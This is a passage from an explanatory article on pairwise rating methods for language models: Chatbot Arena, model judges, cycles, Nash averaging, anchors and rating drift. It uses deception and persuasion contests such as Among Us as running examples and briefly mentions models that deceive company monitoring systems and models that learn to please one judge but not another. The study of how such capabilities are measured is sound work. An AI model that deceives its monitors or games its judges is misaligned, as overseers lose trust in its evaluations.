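| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
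| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| MT-bench | Model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes separated two versions of GPT-4. In both, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such losses have an unusually large effect on a rating. If a model should beat an opponent 95% of the time, removing a loss to that opponent takes away 0.95 expected wins and no actual wins, so the model's rating rises. Removing a loss to an equal opponent takes away only 0.5 expected wins. A model's position can therefore depend on whether it was paired with a weak opponent on a question where the voter had unusual tastes.

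Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because it used 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. But it also had only six models, and the gap between the top two may have been wider. In Chatbot Arena, the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, and a leaderboard should report them that way. This result doesn't mean that the whole ranking was arbitrary.

### The judge is part of the instrument

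Using a model instead of people as the judge can change ratings by more than the gaps between leading models. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for running contests with model judges. The researchers had Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, judge 2,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among 20 models. The resulting ratings differed from those based on human votes by an average of 54 points per model.

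If human voters consider two models equally good, a 54-point error in the gap between them would make it seem that one should win 58% of the time. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 were one point apart on Arena. Some of the 54 points must be noise, since each model had only about 200 comparisons. Noise in Gemma's ratings alone could produce an average difference of around 20 points.

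The form of the judge's verdict also affects the ratings. Lushtaku and colleagues asked Gemma to score both answers out of ten and converted the difference into a probability of winning. This brought the ratings closer to the human ones than recording only a win or a loss did. They consider the result a faithful approximation, and it could well be good enough for a developer who wants a cheap check on a new model, but it isn't good enough to decide which of two closely matched models is more persuasive.

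Human votes aren't a perfect standard either. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemma scored 0.17 against human voters, and the researchers scored only 0.2 when they judged 200 questions themselves. Averaging many votes removes much of this disagreement, but the average still reflects the tastes of the people who visit the site.

A model can also learn to score well with one judge without scoring well with another. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories that one judge model would prefer, and used a different judge to rate the results. In one case, the rating from the second judge rose to 803 during training and then fell to 501 by the end. Raychev and colleagues treat each judge's ratings as a separate scale, so an 800 from one judge isn't equivalent to an 800 from another.

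Persuasion ratings depend most on the judge, because the goal is to convince the judge. In Khan and colleagues' debates, for example, the side with the correct answer had a much larger advantage when people judged than when GPT-4-Turbo did. In deception games, the rules determine the winner, but an impostor's rating in Among Us still depends on how the particular crewmates it plays against judge what it says.

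### Comparing ratings from separate pools

Ratings from separate pools can't be subtracted, because each pool has its own arbitrary zero. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's ranking software, gives an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro is rated 1,124. The same model was rated 1,455 on Arena's leaderboard. Within one pool, a 331-point gap would imply that the higher-rated model wins 87% of the time, but here both ratings belong to the same model.

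A shared opponent can link two pools. Suppose X is rated 1,600 in one pool and Y is rated 1,500 in another, while Z plays in both and is rated 1,400 in X's pool and 1,450 in Y's. X leads Z by 200 points and Y leads Z by 50, so X leads Y by 150 points, although their listed ratings differ by only 100. This works only if both pools use the same rules and judge, and if X's lead over Z equals X's lead over Y plus Y's lead over Z.

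Several shared opponents are much better than one. If the second pool's scale appears 50 points higher based on Z's ratings but 10 points higher based on another shared model's, then either the estimates are noisy or the pools measure different things. Lushtaku and colleagues put their ratings on a common scale using the only model that appeared in all four of their sets of human votes, but one model isn't enough to check whether the scales really match.

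If two pools share no opponents, the data contain no information about the gap between them. Software that uses regularisation will still produce a single list of ratings, but the gap between the pools will come entirely from the analyst's settings.

A balanced schedule, in which every model plays every other equally often, prevents differences in schedule from affecting the ratings, but it requires many games. With 20 models, 100 games per pairing would take 19,000 games, about nine times as many as Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran. The Swiss-style format that Khan and colleagues used needs fewer games. It also gets more information from each game under the Bradley-Terry model, because a game that one side should win 99% of the time provides only about a twenty-fifth as much information as an even one. But it leaves out many of the pairings that would show whether strengths add up. Even a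 balanced schedule can't correct for an unusual pool, as the example with the 95% win rate shows.

Organisers can help readers check for these problems by publishing a match table, which lists the games and wins for every pair of models. Readers can then refit the ratings with different weights or without a particular model, or compare the predicted win rates with the actual ones. In the three-model example, the table would show that A beats C 60% of the time, rather than the 70% the ratings predict.

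LMArena has published its ranking code and data to run it on, but it releases only a fraction of its votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues found that the public data also left out private tests. A match table should come with details of the judge, its instructions and the software version. JudgeArena saves these automatically. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that results from different versions of their software will probably not be comparable.

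## What happens when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A?

No set of ratings can represent this cycle, because A would need a higher rating than B, B a higher rating than C, and C a higher rating than A. A rating system will still produce numbers, but adding copies of one model to the pool can change them. Cycles seem to be rare among language models that answer ordinary questions, as long as researchers average the results over many questions. They may be more common in deception and persuasion, but that is conjecture.

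### Three equal ratings

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of games. A 70% win rate implies a lead of 147 Elo points, so adding the three leads would put A about 440 points above itself. If every pair plays equally often, each model wins half its games. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore rates all three equal and predicts 50% for every pairing. Each prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points, and more games won't reduce the error.

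Equal ratings fairly summarize the three overall records, but they don't help someone who wants to know whether A can fool C. The ratings imply even odds, while A wins 30% of the time.

### Eight copies of C

Now suppose the developer of C releases seven more models that play exactly like it, and every pair still plays equally often. In nine games, one against each opponent, A wins 0.7 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.1 on average, while B wins 0.3 + 8 × 0.7 = 5.9. By symmetry, C's rating is halfway between the other two. If B's strength is x above C's and A's is x below, then matching B's expected wins to its actual wins gives

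1 / (1 + e^(−2x)) + 8 / (1 + e^(−x)) = 5.9

The solution is x ≈ 0.585, or about 102 Elo points, so B leads A by 203 points.

| Models that play like C | B's lead over A | Predicted chance that B beats A | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 70 | 60% | 30% |
| 4 | 143 | 69% | 30% |
| 8 | 203 | 76% | 30% |
| Very many | 294 | 84% | 30% |

A and B haven't changed, and A still usually beats B. B has overtaken A in the ratings only because C, which B usually beats, now makes up more of the pool.

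This could happen by accident on a real leaderboard, because companies release the same model in several sizes and versions, and other developers adapt popular open models. Meta tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. A company could also do it on purpose by entering many models that its best model beats and its rival's best model doesn't. A weaker cycle has a smaller effect. With win rates of 55% instead of 70%, eight copies of C would put B only about 49 points ahead of A.

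In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) give a more extreme example, in which each model in the cycle beats the next about 99% of the time. They rate each model by its average log-odds of winning. Adding one copy of C then puts B the equivalent of 400 Elo points above A.

### Splitting results into ratings and cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues also show how to separate the results that ratings can represent from the results that they can't. Start with a table of log-odds for every pair of models:

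aᵢⱼ = ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ))

Each model's rating rᵢ is the average of its row, counting 0 for the model against itself. The rating part of each entry is rᵢ − rⱼ, and the cyclic part is whatever remains:

cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − (rᵢ − rⱼ)

Ratings can reproduce every win rate exactly only if the leads around every loop of three models sum to zero, so that aᵢⱼ + aⱼₖ + aₖᵢ = 0, where aᵢⱼ is model i's lead over model j.

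Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 65%, and C beats A 60%. In Elo points, the averages are 40 for A, −28 for B and −12 for C, and the table splits as follows:

| | Lead implied by the win rate | Rating part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 191 | 68 | 123 |
| B over C | 108 | −15 | 123 |
| C over A | 70 | −53 | 123 |

With three models, the cyclic part is always the same all the way round. The two parts are orthogonal, which means that their sums of squares add up to the sum of squares of the whole table. A natural measure of the cyclic share is therefore

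cyclic share = Σ cᵢⱼ² / Σ aᵢⱼ²

Here it is 86%. In the 70% cycle it is 100%, and in a table that fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly it is zero.

A large cyclic share doesn't prove there is a cycle. In the earlier example, where A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 60%, the order is clear but the share is 35%, because A's lead over C is smaller than the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C.

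Luck also inflates the share. A table for n models has n(n − 1)/2 separate entries, but the ratings can account for only n − 1 independent differences. If all the models were equally good and played equally often, the average share from luck alone would be about (n − 2)/n, which is a third for three models and 90% for twenty. Researchers should simulate tournaments in which the fitted ratings are exactly right, using the same number of games, and check whether the observed share is larger than the simulated ones. The method also needs results for every pair. Some regularisation is necessary because a model that has won every game against another has infinite log-odds.

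### Extra numbers for each model

The most direct way to represent cycles is to give each model more than one number. In the simplest version of multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues propose, each model has an ordinary rating r and two further numbers, u and v:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ + uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ)))

The extra term changes sign when i and j swap places, as a lead should. The formula can represent the 70% cycle with all three ratings at zero. If (u, v) is plotted as a point on a plane, and A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle with a radius of about 0.99, each has a 70% chance of beating the next.

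Balduzzi and colleagues compared Elo with multidimensional Elo on eight Go programs, seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a program called Zen. Three of the programs formed a cycle. One AlphaGo version beat another in 70% of games, the second beat Zen in almost all of their games, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. Multidimensional Elo predicted the right one in all three, and its overall error across the eight programs was less than half of Elo's. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because multidimensional Elo had 24 parameters, subject to a few constraints, to fit only 28 pairings.

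Readers no longer get a ranking that explains who beats whom. They could rank the models by r alone, but r is an average over the pool, so copies of a model can still distort it. A pool with several different cycles may need four or six extra numbers per model, and more games to estimate them.

### Ratings that ignore copies

Another approach keeps one number per model but changes how much each opponent counts. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) calls a method invariant to clones if adding an agent that mimics another doesn't change how the rest rank against each other. Balduzzi and colleagues' Nash averaging has this property.

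Nash averaging rates models using a second game, in which two people each choose a model, or a random mix of models, to compete for them. Each person's payoff is the log-odds that their choice wins. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither person can improve by changing only their own. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, both people choose each model a third of the time, because an opponent could exploit any other mix. A model's rating is its average log-odds against the equilibrium mix, so all three models are rated zero.

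With eight copies of C, the equilibrium divides C's third among the copies. A still faces B a third of the time and a copy of C a third of the time, so its rating stays at zero, as does B's. When there is more than one equilibrium, the method uses the one that spreads its choices most evenly.

Nash averaging can be very sensitive to small changes. In another of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, A beats B about 82% of the time, B beats C about 82%, and A and C are almost even. If C has the slightest edge over A, all three models are tied. If A has the slightest edge over C, A beats both other models, so the equilibrium contains only A, and B falls about 260 Elo points behind it. One game between A and C could therefore change B's rating this much without B playing.

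This method also takes the choice of opponents away from the evaluator. When one model beats all the others, only results against that model count. An evaluator who wants to know how well models deceive the monitoring systems that companies use may care little about how they do against the best model in the pool.

Nash averaging applies only to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so it doesn't cover a game like Mafia. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu et al., 2025) extends the idea to any number of players and to games in which their interests partly overlap. In this method, a coordinator randomly draws a combination of choices for all the players. The coordinator's probabilities form an equilibrium if no player would do better on average by ignoring the coordinator and always making the same choice. A model's rating is the average change in payoff for a player who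 always chose that model instead. Many equilibria usually exist, so the method uses the one that makes such switches as unattractive as possible. It finds the ratings by solving a series of linear programs, a standard type of optimisation problem.

Marris and colleagues tested this on data from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. They added a third player, who chooses the task and gains when it separates the two models. Four models tied for first, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each was particularly good at something. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet excelled at generating code, for example, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising. A tie is sensible when different models are best at different tasks, but a regulator can't use it to determine which of the four is most dangerous.

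A bigger problem for tracking growth is that neither deviation ratings nor Nash averaging can give a model a rating above zero, because in equilibrium no player gains by switching. A better model would push older ones further below zero instead of getting a record rating. Both methods lack the open-ended scale that made pairwise ratings attractive for measuring dangerous capabilities.

### Cycles in the judge's verdicts

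Much of the evidence about language models comes from model judges. A judge compares three answers to the same question in pairs, and researchers check whether its verdicts form a cycle. Three comparisons have eight possible results, two of which are cycles, so a judge that chose winners at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* checked four sets of three models. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 4.0% and 8.5% of instructions led to inconsistent verdicts, and the rate was highest when all three models were close in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9%, not far from what coin-tossing would produce. Swapping the order of the answers also changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences on more than 96% of instructions.

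Asking GPT-4-Turbo to judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced inconsistency by 17 to 44% compared with choosing an order at random. This didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo. Having the judge reason step by step made its verdicts less dependent on order but more often inconsistent. Allowing ties made both problems worse.

When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. With only one randomly ordered comparison per instruction, cycles appeared but were rare. Ratings depend on the averages, so the 4 to 8.5% figure exaggerates the problem for a leaderboard.

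A 2026 study found similar rates in a different setting. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had three small open models decide which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients should go first. To count the cycles, let sᵢ be the number of comparisons that case i won. In any three cases without a cycle, exactly one case beats both of the others, so

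number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

The paper reports a consistency score from 0 to 1, and its results correspond to cycles in roughly 2 to 5% of triples. This rate is lower than GPT-3.5-Turbo's, but these small models aren't necessarily better judges, because the two studies used completely different material and cases that differ widely are easier to put in order.

Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same when they included more cases. They take this as evidence that the judges' errors don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, under which the share should fall as a list of evenly spaced cases gets longer. But they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets of the same data, and a random subset has the same expected share of cyclic triples as the full set, whatever causes the cycles. The result therefore can't show whether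 the errors follow the model.

Single verdicts can form cycles even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, one game per pair produces a cycle about 20% of the time, because the weaker model sometimes wins. Repeating the games removes these cycles but not systematic ones, which may be why one of the judges, Qwen, produced the most cycles in Pokharel and colleagues' data but also the most similar rankings when they repeated the process.

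Cycles may also be concentrated in a few places. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) found that for every judge they tested, the median document produced no transitivity violations, but the judges were severely inconsistent on a minority of documents.

In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) used this kind of variation to improve a ranking. They had GPT-5 and a smaller open judge, Prometheus, compare 20 models on 80 questions, each in five wordings. Questions with more cycles gave rankings further from Arena's, measured on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (reversed). Keeping only the half of the questions with the fewest cycles reduced the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056 for GPT-5 and from 0.083 to 0.070 for Prometheus.

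Before this filtering, the Bradley-Terry model probably fitted badly in two of eight subject areas when GPT-5 was the judge, and in none when Prometheus was. Even so, on average it predicted new comparisons at least as well as each pair's past win rate did. This agrees with what Tang, Wang and Jin found for human votes on Chatbot Arena. So cycles are probably a small source of error for ordinary chatbot questions.

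Filtering out the topics that produce cycles is riskier in a test of deception. If one model fools another only on certain topics, those topics may produce the most cycles, and removing them would hide the weakness the test was meant to find.

### Are cycles rarer among the best players?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that cycles are most common among middling players. Very weak players lose to nearly everyone and the best players have few weaknesses to exploit, but middling players can have quite different styles, each with its own weaknesses. A plot with skill as height and the amount of cycling as width therefore looks like a spinning top.

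"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" measured how common such cycles are at different skill levels in nine games, including Connect Four, Go on a tiny board and StarCraft II. For most of the games, it generated about 1,000 players by varying the strength and random choices of search programs, and added some that tried to lose. It then found the equilibrium mix of players, set that group aside, and repeated the process with the rest. A large group means many players are needed to cover each other's weaknesses. The groups were largest at middling skill levels and small among the strongest and weakest players.

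This would help ratings of advanced models if deception worked like Connect Four, but deception may be more like Blotto, the exception that Czarnecki and colleagues found. In Blotto, each player secretly divides an army among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. Any predictable division can be beaten, so the groups of strategies that beat one another in cycles keep growing as skill increases. A liar with predictable methods has a similar problem. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* also found that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were least consistent for models of similar quality, as the leading models often are.

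### Why deception and persuasion might produce cycles

Having different skills at lying and detecting isn't enough to create a cycle. Suppose each model has a lying strength L and a detection strength D, and two models play twice, swapping roles. A comes out ahead on average if

L_A − D_B > L_B − D_A

which is the same as L_A + D_A > L_B + D_B. Each model has one total, and totals can't form a cycle.

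A cycle can arise when a tactic works on one listener but fails on another. Suppose A tells detailed stories that usually fool B, B makes appeals to loyalty that usually fool C, and C uses technical jargon that usually fools A. If each tactic works 70% of the time on that target and 30% of the time on the other model, and each pair plays both roles equally often, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. All three models would have the same deception rating, even though each can usually fool one of the others.

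Persuasion contests can also produce cycles even when every judge is consistent. Suppose a third of the judges rank the models A, B, C from most to least persuasive, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of the judges then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox. Separate ratings for each group of judges would remove the cycle and show which model each group finds most persuasive.

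Conversation also allows complicated patterns. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if two players can pass enough information to each other before the result is settled, then for any pattern of wins and losses, some set of strategies produces it. Even noughts and crosses allows any pattern among 47 strategies. But the proof uses players that identify themselves through their moves and then deliberately win or lose according to a table. It shows that long cycles can exist, but gives little reason to expect them among models that are all trying to win.

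It is therefore an open question whether real contests in deception or persuasion contain strong cycles, and the best-known experiments weren't designed to answer it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso mixed different models within each team, so their games don't cleanly show how one model does against another. Mirakhor matched models directly and swapped their roles, but tested only 37 of the 190 possible pairs, so most groups of three models are missing at least one pairing.

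A suitable experiment would have every pair of models play in both roles, then check whether the leads cancel out around each loop. In a cycle with 60% win rates, the total lead would reach two standard errors after about 34 games per pair, compared with about 134 for 55% win rates. Twenty models form 1,140 triples, and around 50 of them would pass that threshold by luck alone, so the researchers would have to retest any apparent cycles with new games.

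## Can a rating change when the model has not?

A model's rating can rise or fall over time even though the model stays the same. This is called rating drift, and it is known as inflation when ratings go up and deflation when they go down. Drift can come from models joining or leaving the pool, from the way organisers set the scale, or from a change in the judge, the questions or the rules. The best protection is to keep several old, unchanged models in every round, but this works only while those models are available and still win some games.

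### Newcomers and leavers

Suppose eleven models start at 1500 under online Elo, where the winner of each game gains the points the loser loses. One weak model falls to 1300, and the 200 points it lost go to the other ten, which now average 1520. If the organisers then retire the weak model, the average rating of the remaining models is 20 points higher than at the start, though none of them has improved.

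The same thing can happen repeatedly. Suppose the organisers keep adding equally weak models at 1500 and retiring each one once it has dropped 220 points below the average of the other ten. If that average is x before a weak model arrives and y after it leaves, then

10y + (y − 220) = 10x + 1500

After ten weak models have joined, the others average about 1635. The inflation would stop when that average reached 1720, because a weak newcomer starting at 1500 would already be 220 points behind, which is the correct gap.

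A strong model has the opposite effect. If one of the eleven rises to 1700 and is then retired, the other ten average 1480. Deflation is the more likely effect for language models, since new models tend to be better than old ones. A strong new model that starts at 1500 takes points from the older models as its rating rises.

*The self-justifying Elo rating system* (Langholf, 2018) describes this problem and proposes calculating every rating from scratch using the results. Chatbot Arena's switch to Bradley-Terry had the same benefit, because a Bradley-Terry fit doesn't depend on starting ratings that could be wrong. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's Elo ratings for Among Us lack this benefit. If someone added this year's models to their pool at 1500, the 2025 models would probably lose Deception Elo, even though they could deceive as well as before.

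### A scale centred on the average

Refitting doesn't determine where the scale starts. If the organisers set the average rating to 1500, adding a model above or below that average shifts all the other ratings. Suppose three models are rated 1400, 1500 and 1600, and a fourth is added at 1800. To keep the average at 1500, the first three have to drop to 1325, 1425 and 1525. The differences between them stay the same, but anyone following only the third model would see its rating fall by 75 points.

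*Auto-Research Arena* (2026), which compares AI agents on language-modelling research, keeps the average rating of each group at 1500. This is fine for comparing agents within a group but would be useless for measuring growth, because the average would still be 1500 if every model were replaced by one 100 points better.

### Updates that create points

Some rating systems change the total number of points even when nobody joins or leaves. Chess gives many juniors a K of 40 and most established players a K of 20. If a junior beats an equally rated adult, the junior gains 20 points and the adult loses 10. FIFA's ranking of national football teams gives the winner of a penalty shoot-out a score of 0.75 and the loser 0.5, so the two scores add up to 1.25 instead of 1. Teams that often reach the knockout stages therefore collect more points than their results justify, as *A Modified Glicko Model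 for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) points out.

Contests with many players make this harder to avoid. Batty (2026), in *An Elo-based Rating System for Topcoder Single Round Matches*, rates programmers by their rank in each contest:

change in rating = K × (log₂ expected rank − log₂ actual rank)

Two equal players each have an expected rank of 1.5. If K is 65, the winner gains 38 points and the loser drops 27, so each contest adds 11 points to the pool. Batty accepts some inflation because contestants also get better with practice. A language model with fixed weights does not get better with practice, so the same rule would make it appear to improve when it had not.

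### Chess and TopCoder

Deflation has been the main problem with chess ratings. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, advised FIDE, the World Chess Federation, on how to fix it. Over five years of games, players rated 200 points above their opponents scored 68% instead of the expected 76%. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) gives the general rule that a rating drifts when a player's true expected score differs from the one in the Elo formula. With a K-factor of 20, a favourite who scores 68% instead of 76% loses an average of 1.6 points per game.

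Sonas blames newcomers whose first ratings are too low. If a player of 1500 strength enters at 1300 and meets a correctly rated 1500 player, the formula gives the established player a 76% chance, but the true chance is 50%. The established player therefore loses about 5 points per game on average. Until about 2013, other newcomers entered with ratings that were too high, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. Then FIDE made it easier to get a rating, and far more people entered near the bottom. The rating list grew much longer, but the number of players rated 2200 or higher stayed between about 20,000 and 21,000.

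Noisy ratings exaggerate the gaps between players, so some of the favourites' shortfall would appear even without deflation. But the shortfall has grown over the years, and newcomers with low first ratings tend to gain points straight away. Both facts fit Sonas's explanation.

In March 2024 FIDE made a one-off correction. According to FIDE, it raised each rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance to 2000, so a player rated 1000 moved up to 1400. *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*, a Chess.com report, puts the number of players affected at about 350,000. FIDE also raised the minimum rating to 1400 and began adding two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents when it calculates a player's first rating. In Sonas's simulations, these changes removed about two-thirds of the problem.

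Results alone reveal little about long-term progress. For example, TopCoder ran rated programming contests from 2001 to 2024. Newcomers started at 1,200 and lost an average of 185 points in their first contest. Batty recalculated the ratings with an entry rating that rises by about 51 points a year, reasoning that later newcomers had more chances to practise. The median rating was 1,198 in the original system and 2,605 in Batty's.

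Batty's ratings predicted results better, but not because of the higher scale. Adding the rising entry rating raised the median by almost 700 points but reduced the prediction error by only about 0.2%. Rankings within contests can't determine the absolute level of skill, as Batty acknowledges, so the same 23 years of results are compatible with very different amounts of progress.

### New questions, new judges, new rules

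A change in the mix of questions can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on 60% of coding questions and 45% of others. If coding makes up 20% of the questions, A wins 48% overall and ranks below B. If coding rises to 40%, A wins 51% and ranks above B.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a similar case from 2025. A new version of the site let visitors ask a follow-up question after voting, and two new models then answered it with the winning answer included in the conversation. Counting these later votes lowered the ratings of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini models did better when the earlier answers had also come from Gemini. LMArena kept Mixtral 8x7B's rating constant throughout, which fixed the level of the scale but couldn't keep the conditions of the comparison the same.

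In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests. These chats involved longer and harder questions, but voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the earlier answers came from the same company. Arena added terms to its Bradley-Terry fit to correct both biases and warned that scores might "shift slightly". Publishing such changes is good practice, since otherwise nobody could tell their effects from real progress.

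Replacing a model judge can cause bigger problems than stricter or more lenient scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), based on 14,882 verdicts, found that a new judge can also rank the items differently or fail to tell them apart. A fixed correction to the scores can't repair either problem. The paper recommends testing a new judge on a fixed set of items before using it, and rescoring everything if the order changes.

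In deception games, the rules affect ratings at least as much. In Mirakhor's self-play experiments, crewmates won far fewer games against two impostors than against one, so adding an impostor partway through a series would raise impostors' ratings without making any model better at deceiving.

### Stricter voters, steadier choices

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether human judges' standards change over time. The study covers 1,260,967 blind votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. Each vote compared two models, and every model was a fixed version, either a dated release that the company had promised not to change or an open model with published weights. Voters could choose one answer, call a tie, or say that both were bad.

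For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Chen and colleagues then checked whether something other than the voters had changed:

| Votes included | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
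|---|---|
| All unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| All, adjusted for the questions' language, content, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
| Easy English questions without follow-ups | 1.30 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| All, counting only trends between changes to the site | 1.03 |
| Same voter and same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |

The last row suggests that individual voters became stricter, although the researchers identified voters by internet address, so some "voters" may be several people. Newcomers who arrived later were also stricter on their first vote. Chen and colleagues think people had got used to better AI. That is plausible, but the average quality of models on the site rose at a nearly constant rate, so the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed steadily.

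Meanwhile, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often as before. In 2024 the stronger model won 66.5% of these votes, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. Comparisons can be steadier than judgments of whether an answer is acceptable. Suppose a voter thinks one answer deserves seven out of ten and another six. If the voter's standard for an acceptable answer rises from five to eight, both answers become bad, but the voter still prefers the first.

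This is good evidence for asking people to compare answers rather than judge whether each is good enough, though the comparisons weren't perfectly stable. In 2023 the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell by as much as 9.4 points, and from December onwards it stayed 4 to 6 points below its starting level. At these win rates, a 5-point fall takes about 40 points off an Elo lead. The early figures come from few votes on a small set of models, so they may not mean much. The 2024 data are still consistent with a change of about 15 Elo points in either direction over seven months.

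Stricter voters can also affect ratings through how a system counts ties. Chen and colleagues counted "both are bad" as half a win for each model in calculating ratings. Suppose the stronger model always wins two-thirds of decisive votes, but the share of votes that are decisive falls from 70% to 56%, roughly as it did in 2024. The stronger model's lead then shrinks from 83 Elo points to 66, although voters' preferences haven't changed. Leaving "both are bad" votes out of the fit would avoid this.

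Absolute verdicts can also be corrected for voters becoming stricter. Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes, 17 appeared to be getting significantly worse. For each model, Chen and colleagues used pairs that didn't include it to estimate how much stricter voters had become, then subtracted that from the model's results. This reduced the average apparent worsening from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The study therefore supports keeping unchanged models in the pool as much as it supports pairwise comparison. It also concerns human opinions, which can become stricter over time, unlike a benchmark with an answer key.

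Nobody has run the same test on deception or persuasion. The votes concern general chatbot answers and end in August 2024. Judges of persuasion could change in a way that affects one model more than the other. If people learn to distrust flattery, a model that relies on it will start losing to one that relies on evidence, even if neither model has changed. The flattering model's rating should fall, because it has become less persuasive to those people, but the fall wouldn't mean that the model had lost any skill.

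### How to anchor a scale

An anchor is a competitor of fixed ability whose rating the organisers hold constant. Open models make good anchors because the organisers can keep a copy. People can also serve as anchors, but they learn and get tired. For a contest that runs for years, the procedure would be:

1. Choose several unchanged models, from weak to strong.
2. Include them in every round, under the same rules and with the same judge, and have each new model play all of them.
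3. Fit the old and new results together, holding the anchors at their original ratings.
4. Replay some of the old games between anchors to check that they still produce the same results.
5. Refit all the data with only the anchors' average held constant, to see whether any anchor has moved relative to the rest.

Suppose the anchors are rated 1400, 1500 and 1600, and a new model plays 100 games against each. If it wins 190 of the 300, its rating is 1600, because a model with that rating should win 76, 64 and 50 games against the three. Other new models can't affect this rating.

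For the fourth step, suppose anchor A beat anchor B in 140 of 200 games last year but in only 120 of 200 this year. A's lead has apparently fallen from 147 points to 70. The change is just over two standard errors, so the organisers should play more games and look for a cause. If a judge decides the winner, they can also have it rejudge last year's saved transcripts. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses this method to separate changes in a judge from changes in the system under test. Saved answers can't change, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed.

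The fifth step detects an anchor that is no longer reliable, perhaps because the company hosting it changed a setting. If one of five anchors weakens by 50 points and the scale depends on the average of all five, the other models' ratings will be about 10 points too high, or 50 points too high if the scale depends on that anchor alone.

Lin and Lensenmayer (2026) built a working system of this kind, *JP-TL-Bench*, for translation between Japanese and English. They chose 20 anchors from nearly 200 models, with win rates spread evenly from about 2% to 96%. A judge model compares each new model's translations of 70 texts with those of every anchor, which takes 1,400 comparisons and costs about $7. The system calculates each new model's score from its own comparisons and the saved results between anchors, so testing another model later can't change that score. Scores are comparable only if the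 anchors, the judge, its instructions and the software are the same.

### When anchors stop working

Once a company withdraws an old model, newer models can't play games against it. In December 2023 Chiang and colleagues collected 1,000 new votes on the March version of GPT-4 and found that it was performing as well as before. They could do this only because OpenAI still offered that version. After an anchor model is withdrawn, we can compare it with newer models only through other models that played both.

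New models can also become too good for the anchors. Lin and Lensenmayer chose their anchors in mid-2025. By January 2026, two newer models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, were winning 97.3% and 97.5% of their comparisons on translation into Japanese, and both scored 9.99 out of 10. Their results differed by about one loss in 680 comparisons. The ten-point scale compresses high scores, but a different scale wouldn't do much to separate results this close. If a new model won every comparison, its fitted rating would be infinite.

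The same problem occurs at the bottom of a scale. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) rated chess programs written by AI agents, using established programs as anchors. Of 24 programs, 12 were too weak to get a meaningful rating from games against any anchor, so their ratings clustered near 1500. Games between the new programs could still separate them. A deception contest should have new models play each other as well as the anchors.

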